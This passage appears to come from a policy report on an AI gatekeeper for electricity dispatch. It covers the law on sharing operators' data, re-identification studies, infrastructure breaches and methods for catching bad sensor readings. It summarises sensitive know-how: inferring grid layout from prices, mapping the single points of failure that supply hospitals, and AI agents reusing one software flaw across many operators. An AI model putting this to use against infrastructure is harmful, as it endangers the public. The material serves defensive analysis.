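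If the pipeline company published the information at 16:02, the grid company would lose its head start and most of the legal risk would disappear. Operators must promptly disclose inside information about their own facilities, and guidance from ACER, the EU agency that monitors these markets, has treated one hour as the outer limit. They publish on inside information platforms, where all traders can see an outage at the same time, according to VERT's *Updated REMIT Framework Strengthens Trust in EU Energy Markets*. New rules on who may run these platforms have applied since 29 April 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data regulations redefine oversight of energy markets across Europe* (2026), although the European Commission's *New energy market integrity and transparency rules* (2026) allows a transition period for most provisions.

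### Rivals' data in one algorithm

At 16:05 the grid company needs 500 MW. Five power companies may have spare stations, and the gatekeeper holds each one's offers, output limits and fuel position. Competition law restricts what rivals may learn about one another's plans, but a shared algorithm can link those plans even if the companies never talk to each other.

The leading American case concerns apartment rents. In August 2024 the Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave the software private lease data, which it pooled to recommend prices to each of them. On this theory, using the pooled data to recommend rents was harmful and illegal even if the landlords never saw one another's figures.

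RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, without admitting wrongdoing and subject to court approval. Under the proposed terms, its software may not use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent for a customer. RealPage may train its models on such data only once the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that held rents up or aligned them between competitors, stop collecting sensitive data through market surveys, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

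Under equivalent terms, a gatekeeper could use year-old archives to build its world model, but not the live offers that describe the present state. Run-time verification would then be impossible wherever a proof depends on what rivals are offering today.

The comparison with RealPage is loose, because RealPage advised competitors on what to charge, whereas a grid company learns from this gatekeeper only whether its plan is safe. Electricity markets already feed rivals' confidential offers into one algorithm every day. A regulated body runs the calculation, and FERC has required it to mask the bidders' identities when it later releases the offers.

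The risk is greater if the power companies are the gatekeeper's customers. Suppose the gatekeeper refuses one company's request to raise output because a rival's private data show that the rival is about to do the same. Each refusal may be justified on safety grounds, but together they coordinate the two companies' output. A California law in force since January 2026 bans common pricing algorithms that form part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it covers tools that use competitors' data to influence output as well as price. A gatekeeper that answers only to the grid company avoids most of this risk.

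### Telephone lines and outage reports

If the compressor stopped because it lost the telecoms link that carries its control signals, the gatekeeper needs information on when the link will be back and whether the same telephone exchange serves the grid company's switches.

The US Communications Act protects records of which telecoms services a customer buys, how they are configured, and where and how much the customer uses them. A telecoms company may not use or disclose these records for an unrelated purpose without the customer's approval, unless an exception applies. But it must disclose them to anyone the customer names in a written request. The pipeline company and the grid company are both customers, so each could have the records of its own links sent to the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper would not receive the records of anyone else on that exchange, apart from totals that identify nobody.

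Outage reports are harder to get and would help less. American telecoms companies must notify the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) within two hours of discovering a major outage, usually defined as one that lasts at least 30 minutes and loses at least 900,000 user-minutes of service (for example, 30,000 people cut off for half an hour). The FCC presumes the reports are confidential because they could help attackers and competitors. Since 2022, federal, state and tribal agencies have been able to apply for read-only access. Agencies with access may share details with people who need them for public safety, but may publish only totals that combine data from at least four companies.

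A private grid company cannot apply for access. Even if it could, access would not help, because two hours is 24 of its gatekeeper's steps and the failure of one compressor's link would be far below the threshold. The gatekeeper would have to get this information through an agreement with the telecoms company.

### Maps of weak points

By 16:10 the gatekeeper's model shows that the failure of one compressor, or of the link that controls it, can cut 2,000 MW of power, which is useful information for both a dispatcher and a saboteur.

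FERC protects details about the engineering and vulnerabilities of energy infrastructure as critical energy/electric infrastructure information. People who want access must show a need for it and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may use the information only for the purpose they stated and discuss it only with other authorised recipients. A gatekeeper that received a network map for dispatch could not reuse it for a different service without new permission.

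A separate American programme encourages companies to report their weaknesses to the government. Officials may not release these reports under freedom-of-information law or use them to regulate the company that sent them. Only trained officials and contractors with a need to know may read the reports, so the grid company's gatekeeper could not read the government's copy. The companies may still share the same facts themselves.

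Under the programme, the government may issue warnings based on protected reports, to particular companies or to everyone, if it conceals the source and any business secrets. A gatekeeper could similarly act on protected data by refusing a request without giving the reason.

Keeping weaknesses secret conflicts with the duty to publish market news. REMIT lets operators delay releasing classified information about protecting critical infrastructure, but a compressor fault would rarely be classified. The pipeline company would have to announce that the compressor had stopped, but could leave out that a single telecoms link had caused the stoppage. FERC's new rule on critical notices requires slightly more disclosure, since a notice must now include the location.

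### Household meters

The grid company could also cover the shortfall by asking households in one district to use less electricity. To check that plan, the gatekeeper needs the district's usage data, which smart meters record every half hour.

The purpose limitation rule in European data protection law requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars it from later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, the organisation considers the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. An electricity supplier that collected half-hourly readings for billing could not assume that it may send them to a gatekeeper.

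The rule allows some reuse. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault. The court saw a real link between fixing such faults and serving the customers, but said Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the work required. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists purposes that automatically count as compatible, including responding to an emergency. A shortage that forces widespread power cuts might qualify, but a 500 MW gap that the grid company can fill by buying reserve power probably would not.

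European law regulates the processing of personal data, which includes use as well as disclosure. A gatekeeper that reads a household's meter therefore needs a legal basis even if nobody sees the readings or the result.

The privacy of household electricity readings is probably the easiest of the five kinds of confidentiality to accommodate, because the gatekeeper has little use for individual readings. Truly anonymous totals fall outside data protection law. British distribution companies already work in roughly this way. Under a privacy plan that the regulator has approved, they may collect half-hourly readings without asking each household, and they combine the readings. Totals conceal some things that matter for safety, such as a patient on home dialysis. A count of medically vulnerable customers on each circuit could fill that gap, if the circuit has enough customers to hide who they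 are.

### Why operators refuse

Regulators argue that missing data already cause harm. New England's grid operator told FERC that it often learned of gas interruptions only after a power station had gone offline, although the information had existed much earlier. British companies report a similar problem within the electricity sector. *Financial Year 24/25 Operational Data Sharing Report* (2025), by the Energy Networks Association, the trade body for British and Irish networks, found that control rooms could not see one another's live data, so they took overcautious measures and bought more backup than they needed. People make these decisions, but a gatekeeper with a conservative bound would also have to be overcautious if it lacked the data.

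The British government has supported more information sharing since the North Hyde fire. The government's *NESO’s North Hyde report* (2025) set out a plan to act on all 12 of NESO's recommendations. One is that operators of critical sites should be able to discuss the security of their supply openly with the energy networks. Another is that NESO and the government should build an overall picture of how critical sites depend on energy.

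The objections come largely from companies whose data other parties would exchange. Of 33 organisations that commented on Order 787, only three opposed it, but many supporters wanted more protection. Gas sellers feared that a pipeline's records would expose their commercial strategy. American Electric Power wanted private data to move only with the owner's explicit consent, and an association of rural electricity cooperatives suggested advance notice, for instance five days. FERC decided that involving the customer in every exchange would be impractical and could discourage sharing. It also refused power producers' request to make recipients destroy or return the data within six months. Unless an operator's own terms require notice, a power station's data could therefore reach a gatekeeper without the owner's knowledge and stay in the archive for years.

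New Jersey's utility regulator raised a different concern, that the No-Conduit Rule limits what a recipient passes on but does less to stop the recipient from exploiting the data for its own benefit. FERC answered that its rules on market manipulation and discrimination cover that. They do, but they depend on someone noticing the misuse, and it would be hard to detect a grid company that tuned its gatekeeper to refuse competitors slightly more often.

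Other critics doubted that the data would help. The American Public Gas Association, which represents publicly owned distributors, argued that pipeline operators do not know whether a power station has enough gas to run, so a grid company that relied on them might misjudge the station. Pipeline operators' reassurances to PJM before Winter Storm Elliott later gave this argument some support. INGAA (2024), the pipeline operators' trade body, points to a shortage of pipeline capacity at peak demand, which better communication cannot fix. Both are limits on what a pipeline feed can do, but neither is a reason to withhold news that a compressor has stopped.

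Companies are also reluctant to share data partly for financial reasons. The Energy Networks Association published estimates of the benefits of CReDo+, a planned tool that would model how failures spread between British networks. For one electricity company's area, the estimates to 2080 are £745 million in direct benefits and £887 million in benefits to society, including £384 million from fewer interruptions to water and telecoms. More than half of the gain would go to society, while the operator would carry the legal risk of sharing. The association adds that British price controls give companies no incentive to plan for failures beyond their own networks.

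### One licence for three networks

CReDo+ grew out of the Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo), a digital twin that predicts how extreme weather could cause failures across electricity, water and telecoms networks. UK Power Networks, Anglian Water and BT agreed to share their data for it despite the legal and commercial barriers.

The project first approached the companies about a separate licence for each organisation that would handle the data. That would have required many contracts, and the companies were taking part voluntarily. According to Digital Twin Hub's *What have we learned?*, the project judged the burden too high. The three companies instead issued one joint licence to the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), a public research body, which stored the data on its own secure platform and controlled who could see them.

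STFC also took on liability for unauthorised access or use. The rest of the technical team shared this liability by signing agreements that repeated the licence's conditions. Each company could therefore hold a single public body responsible if something went wrong, and did not have to assess every engineer and modeller on the project.

A data trust, in which independent trustees look after data on behalf of others, might have suited a permanent service better. CReDo did not consider one in that phase because it had neither the money nor the time for the legal work. Digital Twin Hub says later projects could consider a trust, but warns that each would need its own legal structure and a board separate from both the providers and the users of the data.

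As more companies joined, the platform needed stronger controls. Hartree Centre's *Fortifying climate resilience by increasing security for CReDo* describes proxy software and an authentication service that let each company see the appropriate maps, and the effects of failures in other networks, through an ordinary web browser. The platform used a browser because installing new security software on company laptops might have broken the companies' policies.

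For a gatekeeper, the most useful parts of CReDo are its single licence and the single body responsible for misuse. A similar licence could bind the grid company to the confidentiality that REMIT requires and specify in advance who may see the compressor reading at 16:01. It could not authorise trading on that reading, make it lawful to pool rivals' offers, or change the purpose for which a supplier collected meter data.

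CReDo also had an easier task because it is a planning tool and its three original companies do not compete with one another. Its flood model does not offer anyone a quick profit, such as £150,000 in 44 minutes. The body that ran a gatekeeper might be liable for wrong verdicts as well as for leaks, and a wrong verdict could black out a city. Few public research bodies would accept that liability on the terms that STFC did.

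Sharing live data takes longer to arrange, even between companies in the same industry. The Energy Networks Association's 2025 plan for sharing live data between NESO and the distribution companies puts the data-sharing agreements in the final step, after the participants have settled governance, compared their systems and agreed what the data are for.

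## What pooled data reveals and what its theft would cost

A licence such as CReDo's can settle in advance who is liable if data leak, but how much harm the leak does depends on what the data reveal. Data sets from several operators can together reveal what none reveals alone, and security specialists call combining them in this way aggregation. An operator could check its own feed carefully and wrongly conclude that it is harmless, because the harm comes from combining it with another operator's feed to the same gatekeeper.

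The evidence comes from electricity markets, phone companies, smart meters and government databases rather than from gatekeepers.

### A grid map from public prices

In many electricity markets, each major point on the grid has its own price, which the market operator recalculates every five minutes. If no line is full, the cheapest available power can reach everyone and prices are almost equal. When a line reaches its limit, power becomes more expensive on the far side. The effect on the price at every other point depends on how the grid connects it to the two ends of the full line, so an outsider can try to infer how the lines are connected from the prices.

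An example with three substations shows how prices can reveal a grid's connections. A line at full capacity joins A and B, and electricity costs £40 at A and £80 at B. An outsider who does not know how the third substation, C, is connected can work it out from the price there. The price is £40 if C has a line only to A, £80 if it has a line only to B, and £60 if identical lines run from C to both.

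On a real grid the outsider does not know which lines are full either. Kekatos, Giannakis and Baldick (2013), in *Grid Topology Identification using Electricity Prices*, showed that the problem can still be tractable. Leaving out small corrections for energy lost as heat, the prices satisfy

Π = B⁻¹S.

Each column of Π lists the price differences across the grid in one five-minute interval. B describes the lines, and its entry for any two substations is zero if no line joins them. S records the effect of lines that are at capacity. The outsider sees only Π, which many combinations of B and S could produce. The algorithm favours combinations with many zeros, because a typical substation has only a few lines and few lines reach capacity at once.

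The first test used a standard model grid with 14 substations and one simulated day of prices. At least one line was full in 168 of the 288 intervals. An ordinary processor produced an approximate map from those prices alone in less than a minute. In *Online Energy Price Matrix Factorization for Power Grid Topology Tracking*, Kekatos, Giannakis and Baldick (2014) moved to a grid of 30 substations and recovered much of its layout from 240 sets of prices, although only three lines were ever full. They then simulated a month in which the operator swapped two lines for two others on 15 January. The algorithm detected one swap promptly. It had wrongly shown the other new line as active before the swap, but its estimates moved in the right direction afterwards.

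These results show that the inference is possible, but not that it would work on a real grid. The researchers generated the prices with the same simplified physics that the algorithm assumes, and they gave it the average number of lines per substation. Real markets can have thousands of price points. High-voltage lines are visible from the road, so their layout is less secret than their electrical properties or which lines are in service today.

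The result matters to a gatekeeper because prices reveal the layout as a side effect of being calculated using it, and a gatekeeper also calculates its verdicts from private data. A power company that submitted many plans and noted which ones failed could in principle deduce some of its neighbours' limits. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, much less than a price, but a company that asks every five minutes gets 288 verdicts a day.

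### Four places or five meter readings

Removing names from personal data often fails to hide who the people are. In the United States, the researcher Latanya Sweeney identified a state governor's anonymised health record because he was the only patient with his combination of birth date, postcode and sex.

Phone records have the same weakness. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) used 15 months of records on 1.5 million people, with each person's location given to the nearest antenna and hour. Four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data less precise helped little, because uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution. By that rule, four points would still single out about 75% of people in data ten times coarser.

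Critics replied that people stand out in a sample of this size but would blend into the records of a whole country. By one estimate, four points would single out only 1% of people in a data set of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the method behind that estimate on real records. From a sample of 200,000 people, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%.

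Their own model put the share at 93% for 60 million people and four points. Their lower bound, which assumes that people move independently of one another, was only 22% for four points but 87% for five. The exact risk from four points is therefore uncertain, but a country's size is poor protection against someone who knows five.

A grid company's gatekeeper has no need for phone records, but one for a mobile network might well hold them.

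Smart-meter readings are closer to what a dispatch gatekeeper might collect. In *Unique in the Smart Grid*, Voyez, Allard and colleagues (2022) studied a year of data from Enedis, France's main electricity distributor, with daily totals from about 25 million homes and half-hourly readings from about 2.5 million. Five consecutive half-hourly readings were enough to make more than 90% of homes unique.

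Rounding to the nearest 100 watts reduced the share of homes with unique readings to 40%, even with seven readings. Rounding to the nearest kilowatt reduced it to about 0.5%, which is still some 12,500 homes. It also made the data nearly useless, because most readings lie between 500 and 1,500 watts and so round to one kilowatt. Households were more likely to have unique readings on winter evenings, when their data would be most useful to a gatekeeper, than on summer nights.

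To identify a home that has been singled out by its readings, the attacker also needs some of the same readings from a source that has the customer's name, such as a supplier's billing system or the app for a smart plug. With a match, the attacker can attach the name to a whole year of readings. Because so few readings are needed to single out a home, even a small leak elsewhere can let an attacker identify homes in a large anonymous archive.

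What the archive would then reveal depends on how detailed it is. Liang and Wang (2023), in *Hybrid Transformer-RNN Architecture for Household Occupancy Detection Using Low-Resolution Smart Meter Data*, trained a neural network to detect from hourly data whether anyone was at home. It was right about 92% of the time in five Swiss households, but always answering "at home" would have been right about 80% of the time, because someone was usually home. Liang and Wang trained and tested the network on the same five homes, and they gave it voltage and other electrical measurements as well as consumption, so a burglar with an ordinary meter feed from an unfamiliar street would probably do worse.

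Half-hourly readings are also too coarse to show which appliances a family uses, according to *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* (Nanjundamurthy, Misra and Little, 2026). Their system combines the readings with the household's questionnaire answers, and can then divide consumption among nine kinds of appliance more accurately than two rival systems. The residents cooperated, and the aim was to help them save money. But a thief could replace some of the answers with other records about the home, so the coarseness of one data set gives limited protection once someone combines it with another.

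District totals, which are usually enough for dispatch, avoid most of this risk.

### People, firms and defences

Companies have electricity profiles too. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (2018) warns that the power consumption of a factory or data centre can show competitors how its business is doing. It also points out that encrypting data in transit does not protect it from the recipient. A power company that fears its rivals would therefore have to trust both whoever runs the gatekeeper and the gatekeeper's defences against outsiders.

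The damage from a theft, and how long it lasts, depends on whether the data describe people, firms or defences.

| Data about | Examples | Who could exploit them | How long they stay useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | When a family is out; where someone sleeps | Burglars, stalkers, foreign intelligence services | Often years, because people seldom change their homes or routines |
| Firms | A stopped compressor; a factory's falling output; tomorrow's offers | Traders and competitors | Minutes to months, until the news is public |
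| Defences | Hours of backup power; types of alarm; the only substation that supplies a hospital | Saboteurs and hostile states | Until the owner rebuilds, which may take years |

Leaked information about defences is the hardest to make obsolete. A hospital cannot quickly switch to another substation, so knowing which one supplies it remains useful to an attacker. Leaked news about a pipeline gives a trader an advantage only until the pipeline company publishes it.

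The grid company would use a map of such dependencies to decide which substation to protect or restore first, but a saboteur who obtained it could use it to decide which one to attack. Suppose that a region has 500 substations and that losing any one of five would close a hospital or an airport. A saboteur who can disable only one substation would have a 1% chance of hitting one of those five by picking at random, but could be sure of choosing one with the map.

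The CNI Knowledge Base is Britain's attempt at such a map. *Improving our understanding of Critical National Infrastructure*, published by the National Cyber Security Centre in 2023, calls it the "Single Source of Truth" on the subject. Government departments first list the essential functions in their sectors and the systems that provide them. For each system, they then record the damage its failure would do, the organisations and supporting systems behind it, and the effects on other sectors. Officials can view the result on a map or as a network of links. Only people with the right security clearance can access it, and only inside a secure environment.

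In October 2025, a minister told Parliament in a written answer that the tool's roll-out across government was complete and that departments were already using it to study possible hazards and threats (Jarvis, 2025, *National Security*). Departments therefore have access to the tool, but the map may still be incomplete, as the assessment of effects between sectors was unfinished that June. A defence minister added that the next phase has funding for 2026/27 and that officials were discussing "appropriate classification levels" (Carns, 2025, *National Security*).

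Choosing a classification level is difficult because too much secrecy can leave energy networks unaware of what a failure would do, as they were at Heathrow. Some dependencies are already public, such as Heathrow's supply from North Hyde, which was in the news in March 2025. The most sensitive entries are those that outsiders could not guess, such as a pipeline compressor and a grid company's switches relying on the same telephone exchange. These entries would also improve a gatekeeper's world model the most.

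A gatekeeper would be harder to isolate than the Knowledge Base because it has to compare its map with feeds from outside companies every few minutes, while officials can study a map in a closed room.

### The cost of one more copy

Some simple arithmetic shows how much risk a pool adds. The figures here are invented, because nobody has measured them for a gatekeeper.

Suppose 20 operators each have a 5% chance per year of a breach that costs £10m. Together they expect to lose £10m a year (20 × 5% × £10m). They then send copies of their data to a gatekeeper, which guards them better and has only a 2% chance of theft per year. A thief who takes the pooled copy gets all 20 data sets, which would do £200m of damage if stolen separately. The thief also gets the links between them, such as which substation supplies which compressor.

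If V is the extra damage that the links make possible, the copy adds

2% × (£200m + V)

to the expected loss. The first part comes to £4m a year. If V is £300m, the second part adds £6m and the total expected loss doubles to £20m.

| Case | Originals | Added by the copy | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | £10m | £0 | £10m |
| Pool, links worth nothing to a thief | £10m | £4m | £14m |
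| Pool, links worth £300m | £10m | £10m | £20m |
| Same pool, chance of theft cut to 0.2% | £10m | £1m | £11m |
| Pool, links worth £3bn | £10m | £64m | £74m |

The third column is positive whenever theft is possible. The operators must keep the original data to run their systems, and protecting the copy does not protect the originals. Better security can therefore make the added loss very small, but not negative.

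Pooling also makes very large losses more likely, which the averages don't show. Without the pool, the operators lose £50m or more in about one year in 400, if their breaches are independent. With the pool, they face a 2% chance each year of a single £500m loss, or about 18% over ten years. In practice, breaches are not fully independent because operators buy software from the same suppliers, so very bad years would also occur without a pool, though probably much less often.

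The value of the links may grow faster than the number of operators in the pool, because twenty operators form 190 pairs and ten form only 45. If every pair contributes equally to the £300m, a pool of ten has links worth about £71m. The added risk is then 2% × (£100m + £71m), or about £3.4m a year, so halving the number of operators cuts it by roughly two thirds. Real pairs differ widely in value, so leaving out the few most revealing links could help even more.

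A pool can still be worth its risk. In the dispatch example, a feed from the pipeline company removed the need for 1,500 MW of reserve. If that reserve costs £100 per megawatt-hour and the grid company would otherwise need it for three hours on 20 evenings a year, the feed saves £9m, which nearly covers the £10m that the full pool adds. But the saving requires only one number from one pipeline company, and the other 19 operators' data contribute nothing to it, so the pool should include a data set only if that data set's own benefit justifies its risk.

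### Three breaches

The three breaches described here hit data stores that resemble a gatekeeper's pool in at least one respect. They can show what attackers look for and what happens afterwards, but not how often such stores are breached, because secure stores rarely make the news.

*Chemical plants and infrastructure links, 2024.* The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises American organisations on security. Its Chemical Security Assessment Tool recorded which dangerous chemicals high-risk sites had and how much, where the sites were vulnerable, and what barriers, alarms and cyber defences they used. It also held personal details of people the sites had submitted for terrorism checks, sometimes including passport numbers. This information was more dangerous together than separately because it covered what was worth attacking, how a site defended itself and who could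 get in.

An intruder reached the system through an Ivanti remote-access device on 23–26 January 2024. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* explains that investigators found no evidence that the intruder took data or got beyond the device. The data were encrypted, and the intruder's type of access did not extend to the keys. CISA still treated the files as possibly exposed. It took the system offline, notified the sites and offered 18 months of identity protection to people it had checked between December 2015 and July 2023. It could not write to them directly because it had never had authority to collect their addresses.

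A second CISA system went offline. The Record's *CISA forced to take two systems offline last month after Ivanti compromise* cites an unnamed source who identified it as the Infrastructure Protection Gateway, which holds information on how American infrastructures depend on one another. CISA would neither confirm nor deny this. If the source is right, intruders reached a system that held the kind of information a gatekeeper would need, though there is no public evidence that they took it. CISA was well placed to know the danger. It had ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the same Ivanti products by 2 February, a week after it detected the intruder on its own device.

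*Phone records and wiretaps, 2024.* US law requires American telecoms companies to build their networks so that police and intelligence agencies can intercept calls when they have legal authority. The companies' systems therefore hold records of who is under surveillance, as well as everyone else's call records. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, broke into several of these companies. The Record's *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps* reports that the call records show whom a person spoke to, when, for how long and from where. They therefore include the times and places that identify individuals in location data.

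The group took call records in bulk, mostly those of people in the Washington area, a senior FBI official told Axios (*Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks*, 2024). In fewer cases, it sought particular people's calls and messages. It also stole information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests, which China could use to identify which of its agents the United States was watching. SecureWorld (2024) reported that the group had access for "months or longer". The wider campaign reached more than 80 countries and hit sectors such as transport and lodging, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*.

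In at least two companies, the attackers were already exploring other parts of the network before they moved to the wiretap systems, an FBI official said in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The wiretap systems were a valuable target but not always the way in. A gatekeeper's pooled data could attract attackers in the same way, and even if the gatekeeper's own defenses were strong, attackers could try to reach the data through any connected operator.

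The official response included guidance for telecoms companies on keeping logs of network activity, listing all their devices and changing default passwords. Such large companies needed this advice, which is a bad sign for a gatekeeper that would get some of its feeds from much smaller ones.

*Company results, 2016.* Listed companies file their reports through EDGAR, a system run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies could send a test file first to check that EDGAR would process it. Some test files contained real results that were not yet public, although companies did not have to include them.

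A hacker extracted such files, and traders used them before each company published its results. SEC (2019) put their profits at no less than $4.1 million from trades ahead of at least 157 announcements between May and October 2016, or about $26,000 per announcement. The pipeline fault in the earlier example would have earned a trader £150,000 in 44 minutes, so news about energy supplies could be worth stealing for money alone.

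The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but realised only in August 2017 that someone might have traded on the files, as Finextra reported. It then brought in more staff and planned to hire outside consultants. According to ThinkAdvisor, it also set out to identify and review every current and planned system that held market-sensitive or personal data. In 2019 it charged nine defendants. The hacker had earlier targeted newswire services, which hold many companies' announcements shortly before release. Like the newswires and the SEC, a gatekeeper with feeds from 20 operators would hold confidential information from many companies in one place.

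The value of combining data differed from breach to breach. The EDGAR traders exploited separate facts about individual firms and didn't need to link them. Salt Typhoon gained much more from connections, because a call record shows a relationship between two people and a surveillance request shows a government's interest in one of them. CISA's files would have been most useful to a saboteur who combined them. The £300m in the calculation therefore has some basis in what attackers have sought, but none of these cases shows how large the figure should be.

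### Attackers with AI

AI makes stolen data easier to interpret. Software can learn to pick out individual appliances from a home's total electricity use, without access to the appliances. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) treats this as an attack and tests a defence against six models on two public data sets of minute-by-minute readings. A home battery that added misleading patterns cut the models' detection scores by about 80%. The researchers built and ran the attacks themselves, so the results don't measure how often criminals use such software. The readings were also much more frequent than the half-hourly ones that French and Irish meters collect.

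AI can also help with the break-in. An AI agent that finds a flaw in one operator's software can look for the same flaw at the other 19 with little extra effort. This raises the chance of a breach for both the operators and the pool, and makes simultaneous breaches more likely. If AI doubled every probability in the calculation, expected losses from the originals would rise from £10m to £20m a year, and the copy would add another £20m.

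AI could also weaken the protection of keeping data apart. Joining records from several companies used to require analysts who understood each company's formats. Suppose AI makes this effortless, so that a thief who breaks into two operators separately can exploit the links between their data as easily as if they had pooled it. With a 5% chance of a breach at each, the chance that both operators in any given pair lose their data in the same year is 0.25%. The expected damage from links is 0.25% of £300m, or £0.75m a year, compared with £6m from the pool.

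If every chance of a breach doubles, the figures become £3m and £12m. The pool is still more dangerous, but by a factor of four instead of eight. The gap would narrow further if one attacker hit many operators through a shared supplier.

### Better guards and less storage

Supporters of a central store can reply that it would be better protected than many of its contributors. A specialist body can afford staff to watch the system day and night, which a small gas distributor may not be able to do. CISA's case partly supports this argument, because encryption and well-hidden keys seem to have kept the data safe after an intruder reached the system.

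The calculation already assumes that the pool is better protected, with a 2% chance of theft compared with 5% for each operator. The pool still adds risk because the operators keep their original data. The argument for pooling is stronger if the operators would otherwise send their data to one another. If 20 operators each sent a copy to the other 19, they would create 380 copies, many of them held by the companies with the weakest security. A single well-protected store could then reduce the total risk.

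CISA's protection may also be hard for a gatekeeper to match. Encryption works best on files that are rarely used. An ordinary gatekeeper has to decrypt its data every few minutes to reach a verdict, so the keys are in almost constant use, although some designs avoid this.

A second reply is that the gatekeeper need not keep live data. The 16:01 pressure reading has no value to a trader after the news becomes public at 16:45, and the gatekeeper has little use for it once a newer reading arrives. If the gatekeeper deletes readings after an hour, a thief who gets in once finds an hour of data instead of years. Old records were part of the problem at CISA, where those possibly affected included people the agency had checked eight years earlier.

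Deletion is a good defence against a thief who makes a single copy, but it does little against one who keeps access. Salt Typhoon had access for months and could have recorded a feed as it arrived, whatever the owner deleted afterwards. The EDGAR traders needed each file only for the short time before publication, when a gatekeeper would still be using it. A short storage period does not guarantee anonymity either, because most homes have a unique pattern in as few as five half-hourly meter readings.

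The gatekeeper has to keep slow-changing data, such as the map of dependencies and the details of backup power, because it needs them for every verdict. These are also the data that would help a saboteur most. Deleting live readings would therefore protect firms' commercial secrets much better than it would protect their defences.

Investigators need old readings too, as the missing recordings from the Iberian blackout showed. If a gatekeeper allowed a plan and deleted the readings it had used to check it, and the plan then blacked out a city, nobody could tell whether the fault lay in the data, the world model or the proof. The grid company could keep those readings for a fixed period in a store with no network connection. That would make them much harder for remote attackers to reach, but employees with access could still copy them.

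## False, late and withheld data

Unlike theft, false, late or missing data can make the gatekeeper's verdicts wrong, because a certificate holds only for the starting state that the data describe.

### From the gauge to the verdict

In the earlier example, a compressor on the gas pipeline stops at 16:00. Suppose the pressure at the power station is 56 bar then and falls by 1 bar every five minutes. The station's certificate assumes a pressure of at least 50 bar, which holds only until 16:30. The gatekeeper can find this out in time only if a pressure reading gets through six steps intact.

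| Step | What can fail | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The gauge freezes, drifts or suffers tampering | A second gauge, or a different quantity that depends on the same pressure |
| Operator | Software repeats the last value after a fault, or staff alter the figure | Later events; another company's records |
| Exchange link | Messages arrive late, altered or not at all | Digital signatures and numbered messages |
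| Time stamp | A true reading carries the wrong time | Regular comparison of clocks |
| Gatekeeper | Software assigns the reading to the wrong pipe or misreads its units | Range checks and test messages with known answers |
| Verdict | It arrives after the grid has changed | An expiry time on every verdict |

A wrong time stamp can make an accurate reading misleading. Suppose the gauge measures 52 bar at 16:20, but the message waits in a queue and the pipeline company's software stamps it on departure at 16:35, when the real pressure is 49 bar. The gatekeeper has received an accurate number from the right company over a secure link, but it wrongly concludes that the station has enough gas.

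Delay does less harm if the gatekeeper knows about it. If pressure in the pipe physically cannot fall faster than 1 bar in five minutes, the 56 bar measured at 16:00 guarantees at least 50 bar until 16:30. The gatekeeper can give the certificate that expiry time and refuse to rely on it afterwards. The 52 bar reading from 16:20 is also valid only until 16:30, but with the wrong timestamp, the gatekeeper would rely on it until 16:45, 15 minutes too long.

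The exchange link is the easiest step to secure. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies, recommends cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if anyone alters the data) and digital signatures, which show who vouched for the data. It also recommends keeping a record of where each item came from, in a form that nobody can edit unnoticed. The guidance is mainly about data for training AI, but the same methods suit a feed. They protect a reading only from the moment the operator signs it, so a wrong reading from a frozen gauge can still carry a genuine signature.

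### Comparing readings with one another

Grid companies have long had to deal with bad meters, and they do it through state estimation, which means computing the most likely condition of a network from many imperfect measurements. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

z = Hx + e.

The list z holds the meter readings, and x holds the unknown quantities that describe the grid's condition. The table H, calculated from the layout and electrical properties of the lines, converts x into the readings perfect meters would give. The list e holds the real meters' errors.

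A grid normally has more meters than unknowns, so some readings are redundant. A computer finds the estimate x̂ that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to the more precise meters. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, the gap between the actual readings and those that x̂ implies. If the overall size of the residual exceeds a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad.

If a line carries 100 MW from a gas-fired power station to a town and has three equally good meters on it, the only unknown is the flow. The best estimate of the flow is the average of the three readings.

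| Readings (MW) | Estimate | Size of residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99, 101, 100 | 100 | 1.4 | Passes |
| 99, 101, 130 | 110 | 24.5 | Alarm |
| 129, 131, 130 | 130 | 1.4 | Passes |

If each meter is typically off by 2 MW and the company accepts a false alarm in one test out of 100, the threshold is about 6.1 MW. The single reading of 130 MW produces a residual far above that. The usual next step is to discard the reading with the largest residual and repeat the calculation, which here gives the correct 100 MW. But if all three meters are wrong by the same amount, the residual is the same as if all three were right.

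Setting the threshold also involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed errors. At a rate of one false alarm in 100 tests, a gatekeeper that tests every five minutes would get about three a day. Reducing the rate to one in 10,000 would cut this to about one every five weeks, but would raise the threshold to 8.6 MW. A single meter could then be wrong by about 10 MW without triggering an alarm, up from about 7 MW.

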